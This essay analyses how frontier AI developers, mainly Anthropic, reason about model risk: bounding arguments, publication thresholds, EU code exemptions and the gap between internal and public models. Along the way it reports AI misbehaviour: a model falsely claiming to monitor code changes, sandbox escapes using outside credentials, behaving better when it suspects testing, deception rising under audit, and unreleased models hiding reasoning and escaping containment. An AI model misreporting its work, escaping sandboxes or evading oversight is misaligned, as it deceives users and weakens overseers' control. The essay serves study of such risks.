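It can, for risks that depend mainly on what a model is able to do. If a developer has tested its strongest model and judged the danger acceptable, a weaker model with similar behaviour, safeguards and users should be no more dangerous. This is the bounding argument, and it lets a developer run fewer tests on the weaker model. It has three premises and a conclusion:

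1. The developer assessed the stronger model and found its risk acceptable.
2. The new model is no more capable in any respect that matters for that risk.
3. Nothing else about the new model, such as its behaviour, its safeguards or who can use it, adds risk.
4. The new model's risk is therefore acceptable.

The argument also assumes that risk never falls as capability rises. That is reasonable for weapons development, where a weaker model gives less help, but less so for accidents, because a weaker model may make more mistakes or be easier to trick.

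### What Anthropic carried over to Opus 4.8

The clearest example is in the part of the Opus 4.8 system card on automated AI research. Opus 4.8 lay between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on the measures Anthropic used, so the company concluded that its Mythos Preview analysis "bounds the case for Claude Opus 4.8". Anthropic used similar reasoning for other risks, but it gathered very different amounts of new evidence for each:

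| Risk | Earlier finding for Mythos Preview | New evidence on Opus 4.8 | What Anthropic skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | No sustained doubling of progress due to AI; not close to replacing researchers | AECI score, daily use by staff | A new staff survey |
| Novel weapons (CB-2) | Limited help to people who could not already develop them | Automated biology tests | Expert probing, trials with human participants |
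| Chemical weapons | Good at summarising literature, but prone to errors that would lead to failure | The biology tests and one test of organic chemistry | Dedicated expert probing |
| Misalignment (harmful actions on the model's own initiative) | Very low risk, but higher than for earlier models | A new alignment assessment | Nothing stated |

The conclusion on AI research would largely hold without the bound, because Anthropic gave more weight to its researchers' daily experience with Opus 4.8, which did not seem close to replacing them. In one case, a user asked the model to watch several proposed code changes and fix any failures. It repeatedly reported that it was watching them when no process was running. After a second correction, it wrote itself a rule about this, then broke the rule several times. Anthropic acknowledges that such failures are relevant to only half of its threshold,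 because a model with serious weaknesses might still greatly speed up research.

For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied mostly on the upper bound set by the stronger model. It had no new expert findings and inferred the weaker model's limits mainly from its results in biology.

The table omits cybersecurity because the bounding argument can't justify a general release in that area. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public largely because of its cyber abilities, so a weaker model could still be unsafe to release. The case for releasing Opus 4.8 had to rest on how much weaker it was and on its safeguards. In a test with the Firefox browser's code engine, Opus 4.8 produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them. Mythos Preview did so in 70.8% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 1.2%.

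For novel weapons, by contrast, Anthropic had concluded in the Mythos Preview card, though with substantial uncertainty, that the risk would stay low even if it released that model to everyone. That assessment could therefore cover a weaker, generally available model.

### When Anthropic must publish an analysis

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a similar comparison to decide when a new model needs its own published risk analysis. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic must publish one when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than all models whose risks it has already analysed in a Risk Report, system card or other public document. The earlier analysis must concern chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research.

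Mythos Preview met an earlier version of this test in April. Anthropic judged it significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the latest Risk Report. Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview and did not meet the test in May. The policy still lets Anthropic publish an analysis voluntarily, and the card contains one.

In April, Anthropic compared a new model with those in the previous Risk Report. Anthropic says that version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect two days before the release of Opus 4.8, refined the approach to such updates. The Opus 4.8 card instead uses the broader set of all publicly analysed models. Under the April wording, Anthropic would have compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.6 and might have had to publish an analysis. The newer wording avoids repeating work that is already in a stronger model's card, but it also means that a brief analysis of a strong model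 can remove the duty to analyse several later ones.

The policy does not define "significantly". It gives no test, score or margin, and does not specify whether a large gain in one field is enough if the overall level barely changes. This matters for models with uneven strengths, such as Opus 5. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not the substance of its decisions.

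The rule for public releases also depends only on capability, so it would not require an analysis of a new model that was no more capable than its predecessors but behaved much worse. The rule for internal models depends on risk, so worse behaviour could trigger it. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those of all models already analysed. Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, partly close the gap in the public rule because they cover every publicly deployed model.

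### Similar provisions in the EU and at other companies

The European Union has a related provision in the Safety and Security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign the code commit to following it to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, those with systemic risk.

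Signatories must normally have independent evaluators assess such a model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says a company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. Comparable performance on benchmarks is part of the test for similar safety. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report if its model is "similarly safe or safer". Companies may come to treat this comparison as routine. METR (2025) gives "similarly safe or safer models" a separate heading in the risk assessment part of its template for company safety frameworks.

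The EU provision and Anthropic's rule overlap, but they ask different things:

| | Anthropic's policy | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What the company compares | Capability, for public models | Safety, judged partly from benchmarks |
| Reference model | Any model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | A model already shown to comply with the code |
| What a favourable comparison excuses | An extra published risk analysis | Independent evaluation, published summaries |

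Safety is the better standard in principle because it includes behaviour as well as capability. But benchmarks are weak evidence of it, since we can learn little about either model from similar scores on a saturated test. The exemption from independent evaluation also removes an outside check on the claim that justified it. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Opus 4.8 in-house, but the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs also examined the model.

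OpenAI has relied on a looser form of this reasoning. It published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier. Anthropic, by contrast, published the test results behind its comparison for Opus 4.8, so outsiders could dispute the conclusion. A bounding argument would also work with Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, because if one model is below a threshold, any model that is weaker in every relevant way must be below it too.

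### Is the weaker model weaker where it matters?

An overall score cannot establish whether a stronger model's safety assessment covers a weaker one, as the uneven results of Opus 5 showed, so the comparison has to cover each dangerous ability. Anthropic did this for biology with five automated evaluations, several with more than one part. Opus 4.8 scored lower than Mythos Preview on most of them, including a virology test with images, where it scored 47.0% against 57.4%. It also did worse on seven of nine general life-science tests, tied on one and did better on one. But it beat Mythos Preview in two of the evaluations related to weapons, and Anthropic concluded that neither result indicated a greater danger.

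One of these evaluations tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 passed for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes the automated grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. If so, the test doesn't usably measure the stronger model, so it can't support a bound on the weaker one. Anthropic says it does not use this evaluation to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

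In the other evaluation, models study measurements of RNA sequences, predict how well other sequences will work and design new ones. The main prediction score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the sequences in exactly the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than chance. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts:

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
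| Prediction, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| Prediction, top 5% of sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 |
| Best design | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| Median design | 6.84 | 8.98 |

Anthropic argues that the top 5% matters most because a laboratory would make only the most promising candidates. Among those candidates, Opus 4.8 did no better than chance. The argument is convincing, and both design scores support the same conclusion. But Anthropic added this measure after seeing Opus 4.8 win on the original one. A developer that looks for a better measure only when a result is inconvenient will confirm its bound too often, even if each new measure is sensible. Naming the decisive measures before testing the model would be more reliable.

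These exceptions probably don't overturn the conclusion that Opus 4.8 was no more dangerous than Mythos Preview in biology, but they show that Anthropic reached it by weighing conflicting results. The comparison for AI research is also weakened because Anthropic calculated the model's AECI score from fewer tests than usual.

### More users bring new routes to harm

Anthropic wrote its alignment risk assessment of Mythos Preview for a model with a limited release. When it made Opus 4.8 generally available, it assessed two routes to harm that the earlier assessment had not covered.

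One risk is that the model sabotages research at another company that can train frontier models. Anthropic considers Opus 4.8 unlikely to have consistent goals that would lead it to do this, and notes that Anthropic's terms of service forbid the most worrying kind of use. Anthropic rates each of these as a moderate protection. Monitoring is only a weak protection, because Anthropic sees much less of what happens at other organisations than inside its own.

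The other route is through major governments, where a misaligned model could influence the information that reaches decision-makers or exploit weaknesses in critical systems. Anthropic expects governments to adopt AI cautiously and give it limited powers. But it can't fully rule out that an outside adversary has planted hidden behaviour in the model, and it sees little of how governments use the model, which makes realistic testing difficult. For both routes, Anthropic's evidence on whether the model would behave differently outside the company came from "a few very lightweight assessments".

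The bounding argument does not cover these routes because Anthropic had not assessed Mythos Preview for them. Anthropic instead compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, its previous best general-access model, and judged the gain in capability too small to raise the risk significantly. This comparison with a weaker model can show that risk has not risen much, but it cannot show that risk is below a level already examined, as a comparison with a stronger model can.

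Opus 4.8 could be less dangerous than Mythos Preview and still increase the risk from models that anyone can use. Anthropic expected that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would pose chemical and biological risks equal to or greater than those of Opus 4.7. Sonnet 5 also did not advance the company's frontier, and Anthropic rated its alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

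Price can have a similar effect to access. If a weaker model is much cheaper, people may run many more copies of it for longer. Total harm, or the total acceleration of research, could then rise even though no single copy is more capable than the strongest model.

### Behaviour can worsen without a gain in capability

A model's behavior depends heavily on its training, so a weaker model can behave worse than a stronger one. Help Net Security reports how often several Anthropic models used credentials or files from outside a sandbox, an environment meant to contain them. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the more than 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping it.

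| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is the strongest of these models and has the lowest escape rate. Sonnet 5.5, from a cheaper line, has a rate about two thirds higher, so Anthropic could not have inferred Sonnet's behaviour from that of Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.1 was at least as capable as Mythos 5 but escaped about half as often. These rates call for some caution because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

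Anthropic seems to accept that claims about a new model's behaviour need fresh evidence, since it ran a new alignment assessment for Opus 4.8. The model behaved better than Opus 4.7 on most measures, and its ability to act covertly was well below that of Mythos Preview in the two main tests. But it was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it acted on its own, including against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic found that its safeguards closed this gap in practice.

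Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.8 also found behaviour that a comparison of capability scores could not have revealed. The model reasoned more about how graders would score it and more often voiced awareness of being tested. When Anthropic steered it towards treating an audit as real, deception, cooperation with misuse and important omissions increased modestly, but power-seeking and self-preservation did not increase. Anthropic concluded that test awareness was unlikely to have seriously distorted the assessment.

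### How reliable was the first assessment?

When a weaker model's safety conclusion relies on a stronger model's assessment, weaknesses in that assessment can carry over. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported that the model's capabilities had improved faster than the earlier trend. Such an acceleration counts towards the AI research threshold only if AI plausibly caused much of it, and Anthropic attributed the gains to other factors. It concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Seven weeks later, it applied the same conclusion to the weaker Opus 4.8.

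The difficulty comes partly from the threshold's definition, which requires the rate of progress to double. Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined factor of 9. At double that rate, one year would bring two such years of progress, or a factor of 81. Anthropic must then judge whether automation caused a substantial part of the increase, and a benchmark cannot directly measure either the rate or its cause.

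Uncertainty also accumulates across the premises. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that the stronger model's risk is acceptable, 95% sure that the new model is no more capable in the relevant ways, and 95% sure that nothing else adds risk. The chance that at least one premise is false could be as high as 20%, so the bounding argument guarantees only 80% confidence in its conclusion, compared with 90% in the original assessment. Direct evidence about the new model, such as the reports from daily use, can raise this figure.

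A developer may also revise the first assessment after other assessments have come to depend on it. In July, Anthropic supported its safety case for Opus 5 partly with its assessment that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and partly with the finding that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. In September's 5.1 card, Anthropic rated alignment risk as low rather than very low. As it had explained in its August Risk Report, it had become more uncertain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Opus 5 had not changed, but the rating behind part of its safety case was now less reassuring.

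Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's judgements on these risk categories are "a function of vibes". In his view, the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the new model is moderately more capable, and decides whether that crosses a threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions. He tentatively accepts that misalignment risk is low for Mythos 5.2, but he disputes the verdict on automated research.

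Anthropic had already conceded part of this criticism in February, when it wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed the AI research threshold it used at the time required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it had promised a separate sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In its policy, the company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require strong arguments for safety, and it acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong.

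In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic also argues that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less if the protections the threshold calls for are already in place. This works well for CB-1, where Anthropic applies strong safeguards to models that might qualify. It works less well for automated research, because Anthropic's own judgement of whether a model has crossed that threshold helps determine whether it needs an outside review. Under the policy, Anthropic must obtain one for a Risk Report that has significant redactions and covers a model past the threshold.

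### Many small steps

If Model C is no more capable than Model B, and B is no more capable than Model A, then C is no more capable than A. The same inference fails for "not significantly more capable than", because a series of insignificant gains can add up to a significant one.

Suppose that a gain of five AECI points counts as significant and that each new model scores two points higher than the last. If the developer keeps comparing new models with the original one, the third is six points ahead and requires an analysis. But if the developer voluntarily publishes a short analysis of every model, each one joins the comparison set. The next model is then only two points ahead, so the formal duty to analyze a model never applies.

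This is risky if each analysis describes only a small change from the last instead of examining the total risk afresh. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, but still described the overall picture for novel weapons as similar to the one in its latest Risk Report. It used almost the same words for Opus 4.8.

The EU code could have the same problem if it lets a company use one exempted model as the reference for the next. Each model could be similarly safe to its reference, but small differences could add up until the last model is no longer similarly safe to the first. Requiring every reference model to have had its own full evaluation would prevent this.

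Mowshowitz sees the biological weapons results for Mythos 5.2 as a case of gradual change: "The frog continues to boil." He thinks there is only a small chance that this improvement made the model dangerous, but he doubts that Anthropic's method will identify a dangerous model in advance. The risk also accumulates across releases. For example, if each of ten releases had an independent 2% chance of crossing a threshold unnoticed, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 18%.

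Anthropic's policy partly protects against this. In its Risk Reports, the company must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether it has crossed the thresholds. For automated research, it compares the current rate of progress with the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, so the reference point does not rise as AI speeds up research. But a fixed reference point only helps if the developer measures against it often enough, and the tests Anthropic omitted for Opus 4.8 are the expensive ones. A developer could commit to repeating its expert and human trials whenever its models have improved by a set amount since the last full round, however small each release was.

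## How far ahead of public models are the unreleased ones?

From mid-April to July 2026, Anthropic's best disclosed model was between zero and about four AECI points ahead of its best publicly available model, according to the company's published scores. Less is public about the models it has trained since. In November, people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their released ones, but the article contains no measurements of the difference.

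### Anthropic's internal models

Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview when the company gave it to selected partners on 7 April. Ordinary customers had nothing comparable until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic called the most capable model it had trained, so at its release customers were behind only on the topics that Fable's safeguards block.

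A new gap opened within weeks. The August Risk Report describes two internal models. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely even internally. Model 2 is stronger than Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), researchers use it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. Anthropic considers Model 2 a noticeable improvement for internal work, though a smaller one than Mythos Preview was over Opus 4.6.

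Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions of models that Anthropic routinely trains and evaluates but doesn't intend to release, according to a company statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic therefore probably has other unreleased models that it has never mentioned in public, although many of them may be no better than public models.

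Much of the public information about later models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the months in which the training runs ended:

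| Internal model | Training run ended | Relation to released models | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | July 2026 | 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5 | None planned |
| Model 3 | August–September 2026 | Mythos 5.2 is a variant of it | As Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November |
| Model 4 | September–October 2026 | Unknown | None known |

METR's list confirms that Models 3 and 4 exist, but the link between Model 3 and Mythos 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz. Model 3 may also be stronger than its public variant in some skills that could speed up AI development, because Anthropic limited the 5.2 models' gains in those skills. METR also lists an unreleased model from 2022, so keeping models internal is not new.

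### Which unreleased models a Risk Report covers

Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports has a coverage date at most 30 days before publication. The report must cover Anthropic's public models, but it has to include an internal model only if staff were using it by that date and the company has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier Risk Report. Only risks from high-stakes misalignment and automated research count. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.

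These rules leave out models still in training, finished models that nobody uses yet, and internal models that are stronger than the public ones but not significantly riskier. An internal model that is better only at biology would not qualify either. Anthropic can add models voluntarily, which may be why Model 1 is in the August report despite being so similar to Mythos 5. Anthropic may have an internal model that is ahead of its public ones even if a Risk Report includes no internal model.

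The reports also come out too rarely to keep up with new models. Mowshowitz gives the August report's coverage date as 15 July, so staff were probably using Model 2 by then, nine days before the public release of Opus 5. Models 3 and 4 finished training too late for that report, and the next one is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. Unless an internal model is risky enough to trigger the 30-day rule for separate analyses, Anthropic may not publicly explain its decision to deploy the model internally until months later.

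### The gap in calendar time

The simplest measure of the gap is the time between a model's first internal use and its public release, but internal use has no single starting date. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before deploying it internally and at first used it only in places with better controls. The count could start at the end of training, at this limited use, or on the day most staff got access.

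The end point is also unclear, because the public may never get the model. For Model 2, a better measure is how long people waited for any equally good model.

For Mythos Preview, that wait was 63 days from its restricted release to the release of Fable 5, plus the earlier period of internal use. For Model 3, it was between 40 and 100 days from the end of training to the release of Fable 5.2, depending on when in August or September training ended. For Model 2, counting from 15 July, it was 48 days if Fable 5.1 was as capable, or 117 days if only Fable 5.2 was. These cases suggest a lag of roughly one and a half to four months.

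The lag is longer for blocked cybersecurity requests because Opus 4.8 answers them, and that model was more than five months old when Fable 5.2 came out.

### The gap in index points

The next table compares the AECI scores of Anthropic's strongest disclosed model and its strongest general-access model. Mythos Preview counts as the strongest disclosed model in the first two rows, although selected partners could use it.

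| Date (2026) | Strongest disclosed model | Strongest general-access model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Mythos Preview, 158.3 | Opus 4.7, 154.1 | 4.2 |
| 28 May | Mythos Preview, 158.3 | Opus 4.8, 155.5 | 2.8 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5, 161.3 | Fable 5, same weights | 0 |
| Mid-July | Model 2, about 162.8 | Fable 5, 161.3 | 1.5 |
| 24 July | Model 2, about 162.8 | Opus 5, 162.1 | 0.7 |

The scores come from several documents, and Anthropic did not use the same tests in each, so small differences between rows mean little. The May figure is too low if a finished version of Mythos 5 already existed on 28 May, in which case the gap was closer to six points. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 is not more capable overall, which suggests using Fable 5 as the comparison in the last row. The gap there would still be 1.5 points.

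Dividing a gap in points by the number of points gained per year converts it into years. The record on Epoch's index rose from 147.10 in April 2025 to 161.29 in April 2026, which gives a rough rate of 14 points per year. At that rate, Model 2's 1.5-point lead over Mythos 5 equals 1.5 / 14 of a year, or about 39 days.

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. At 28 points a year, the same lead equals only 20 days. The calculation also applies a speed from Epoch's index to a gap on Anthropic's, which is reasonable only if a point means about the same on both.

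The error in the scores matters even more. Mythos 5's 95% range extends about four points either side of its score. If Model 2's range is similar and the errors are independent, Model 2 could be anywhere from about 4 points behind Mythos 5 to about 7 points ahead, which is equivalent to three and a half months behind to six months ahead. The errors are probably not independent, because both scores depend on many of the same tests, so the real range should be narrower, but it would still be wide compared with 39 days.

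The 39-day figure is the gap between two particular models in the summer of 2026. Anthropic has since released stronger models and trained stronger ones internally, and the speed of progress may have changed too, so the gap may now be different.

Converting the gap into time also doesn't tell us how long customers will have to wait. At 14 points a year, the 4.2-point gap on 16 April equalled about 110 days of progress. But Fable 5 came out 54 days later, because Anthropic had already done much of the work needed to build a model at that level.

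### The gap in what models can do

An index averages many skills, including some in which an internal model may have no advantage. Anthropic's CoBench test is closer to what the company wants from its internal models. Models have to diagnose the root causes of past technical problems at Anthropic, and the test excludes problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%.

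Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% on CoBench could fully substitute for its research staff. Model 2's score was about a third of the way from Mythos 5's score to that level, which is much more impressive than a gain of 1.5 index points. But Model 2 scored only eight percentage points higher than Mythos Preview, which beat Mythos 5 on CoBench despite being weaker overall. Some models may therefore do better on the test for reasons unrelated to their general capability.

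Staff estimates suggest a larger difference for later models. In informal polls in October, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. The figure for Mythos 5 had been about half that a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and individual speed is not the same as company speed. Even if the estimates are far too high, the newer model could still help more than Mythos 5 did.

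The internal models do not seem to have replaced researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly through AI-assisted work rather than fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

Models' abilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured improvements in its models, so those tests may show almost no gap between public and unreleased models even when the gap is large.

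### OpenAI and the Axios report

OpenAI has published less than Anthropic about how its internal models compare with its public ones. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. If the solutions are correct, they suggest that the model is more capable than OpenAI's public ones. This evidence is only indirect, because OpenAI might have got similar results from a public model with enough computing power and expert help.

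The broadest claim about both companies comes from Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Axios published on 24 November. It cites more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. They said the models were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Some employees want to keep future frontier models internal, while others think the companies should stop training new ones.

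Mills cites mathematical results and safety incidents as public evidence of the unreleased models' strength. The mathematical results include OpenAI's solutions and a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. A mathematician at Anthropic presented the claimed proof after working with an unreleased research version of Claude. The safety incidents include a hack by unreleased models of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

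An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. In the statements Mills quotes, neither company confirms or disputes that its unreleased models are far ahead.

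The number of sources makes it unlikely that a few disgruntled employees invented the story. But colleagues hear the same internal discussions, so their accounts are not independent, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. "Far more powerful" is also hard to interpret without a test or a named model. A researcher who saw a model solve a problem in their own field for the first time might use those words even if the model was only a few index points ahead.

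The gap between a company's public and unreleased models is usually smallest just after it releases a strong model and largest just before. Mills published the article 15 days after the release of Fable 5.2 and a week after that of GPT-6.2 Astra. If the sources were comparing unreleased models with those two, both companies were still well ahead of their public models when the gap should have been small.

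### Is the gap growing?

The forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that AI progress is visibly accelerating only if internal models are included. Mowshowitz quotes him and largely agrees in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could still believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

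The estimates rise when they include newer internal models. In the system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported that it was improving its models 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimates 1.9 times and attributes the difference to data from models that Anthropic had not yet released.

This does not prove that the gap between internal and public models is growing. Newer models also extend the data by some months, and if progress is accelerating, a series that ends later will show more of the acceleration even if the delay before public release stays the same. The difference is also small compared with METR's 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

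A simpler argument for a growing gap is that faster progress widens it even if companies wait no longer to release their models. With a delay of 60 days and progress of 14 points a year, unreleased models are 2.3 points ahead of public ones. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, the same delay produces a gap of 4.4 points. To keep the gap at 2.3 points, companies would have to cut the delay to about 32 days.

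The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but the delay may not have stayed constant. The known delays are too few and too imprecise to show a trend. On the AECI, the gap was larger in April than in July.

Each release reduces the gap, so it is fairest to compare similar points in the release cycle. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic said it had never trained a more capable model. When Fable 5.2 came out in November, Anthropic had already finished training Model 4. If Model 4 is stronger than Fable 5.2, which seems likely but is undocumented, the gap right after a major release grew between June and November. This is modest evidence that the gap is widening at Anthropic. There isn't enough information to make the same comparison for OpenAI.

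### Why companies withhold models

Safety is the best-documented reason for holding a model back. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities and released a model of that class to everyone only after adding safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that these safeguards affected about 5% of ordinary requests. Users also had to let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz explains that a stronger model can be more dangerous even if it behaves better, because people will give it more important work and supervise it less, so its rare failures can do more damage.

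A model withheld from release can still cause harm during testing or internal use. Anthropic disclosed over the summer that its models had carried out three cyberattacks during tests, and SiliconANGLE reports that an unreleased model was responsible for one of them.

Some models stay internal because they were never meant to be products, which is the reason Anthropic gave for Model 2. Mowshowitz thinks the model may be highly specialised for internal tasks, which would fit its large lead on CoBench and its small lead on the AECI. The company may still use what it learned from such a model in a later product, as it apparently did with Model 3 and Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic may also have had other reasons for keeping Model 2 internal, and Mowshowitz points out that it could be too dangerous to release or too useful to competitors.

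There is good evidence that Anthropic worries about helping competitors. It built countermeasures into Fable 5 to stop rivals from using it for advanced machine learning, and it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Help Net Security reports that it also tries to prevent illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. Withholding a model from outsiders prevents them from distilling it. But none of this shows that Anthropic withheld any particular model because of competition.

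The evidence that cost and scarce computing capacity kept stronger models from being released is weaker. Fable 5 is larger than Opus 4.8, slower and more expensive to use, and in June Anthropic was prepared to remove it from subscription plans if demand was too high. The company may therefore have had trouble serving a still larger model to everyone. But it released Fable 5 at a higher price, so cost alone did not prevent that release. Mowshowitz also sees the relatively low adoption of Fable 5 as a reason for Anthropic to hold back a model like Model 2.

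How long the gap lasts depends partly on the reason for it. More data centres and cheaper models would relieve a shortage of computing capacity, and a company can finish an incomplete model. A safety problem can last much longer, because researchers may not solve it before the next, stronger model is ready. Some of Mills's sources would accept a permanent gap and suggest that companies keep their best models internal, giving the public access only through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields.

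## How can outsiders check claims about models they cannot use?

Outsiders usually need the developer's help to check claims about models they cannot use. When Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview, customers could test Opus 4.8 but not Mythos Preview. Claims about a company's whole range are even harder to check. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained, but testing Mythos 5 could not rule out a stronger model that nobody outside the company had heard of. An outsider would need a list of every model the company had trained and some reason to believe that the list was complete.

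### Testing before release

The most direct check is for an outside organisation to run its own tests on a model before the public can use it, so that it doesn't have to trust the developer's scores. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations. They tested it for cyber abilities, loss of control, harmful manipulation and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic used their results in its own risk assessment.

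The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system shows what such access can establish. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, which is evidence from outside Anthropic that the withheld model had an unusual ability. But the model succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, and ten attempts are too few to measure a difference between models well. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If another model failed all ten of its attempts, the difference could still be due to chance. With two equally good models and three successes between them, all three would fall to Mythos Preview about one time in ten.

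Testers also work to a deadline. Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February and announced the restricted release six weeks later. An outside group that got access on the same day as the staff would have had those six weeks to set up, run and interpret its tests, and less time if it had waited for the final version.

Organisations that rank models need access too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examined whether Mythos Preview broke with the earlier trend on the ECI. Epoch AI had not released an official score for the model, so he used other people's estimates. Unless the estimators had access to the model, they had to rely on results that Anthropic chose to publish. An estimate based on published results can put a model on a common scale, but it can't reveal errors in those results.

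Even a perfect test of one model cannot show whether its developer has a better one. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and published a summary. METR also announced that it would periodically assess the risk from each company as a whole and combine the results into a picture of the industry. It planned to use tests of the most advanced models, evidence of real-world effects, extrapolation and information requested from the companies. Only the requested information is likely to reveal a model that a company has not mentioned.

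### When testers get a different snapshot

Training may continue while outsiders test a model, so the version they examine can differ from the one released. This matters most if the developer deliberately changes what the model can do. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic limited that model's gains in some AI research skills during training, so a snapshot saved before the limits took full effect could be better at such work than the released model.

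If testers measure such a snapshot at 70 on a set of research tasks and the released model would score 60, their result overstates what customers can do with the product. But it is sound evidence about the developer frontier, because the company did have a model that could score 70, even if it never sold it. A claim that the release "does not advance the frontier" could then be true merely because the company's own earlier snapshot had already set the record.

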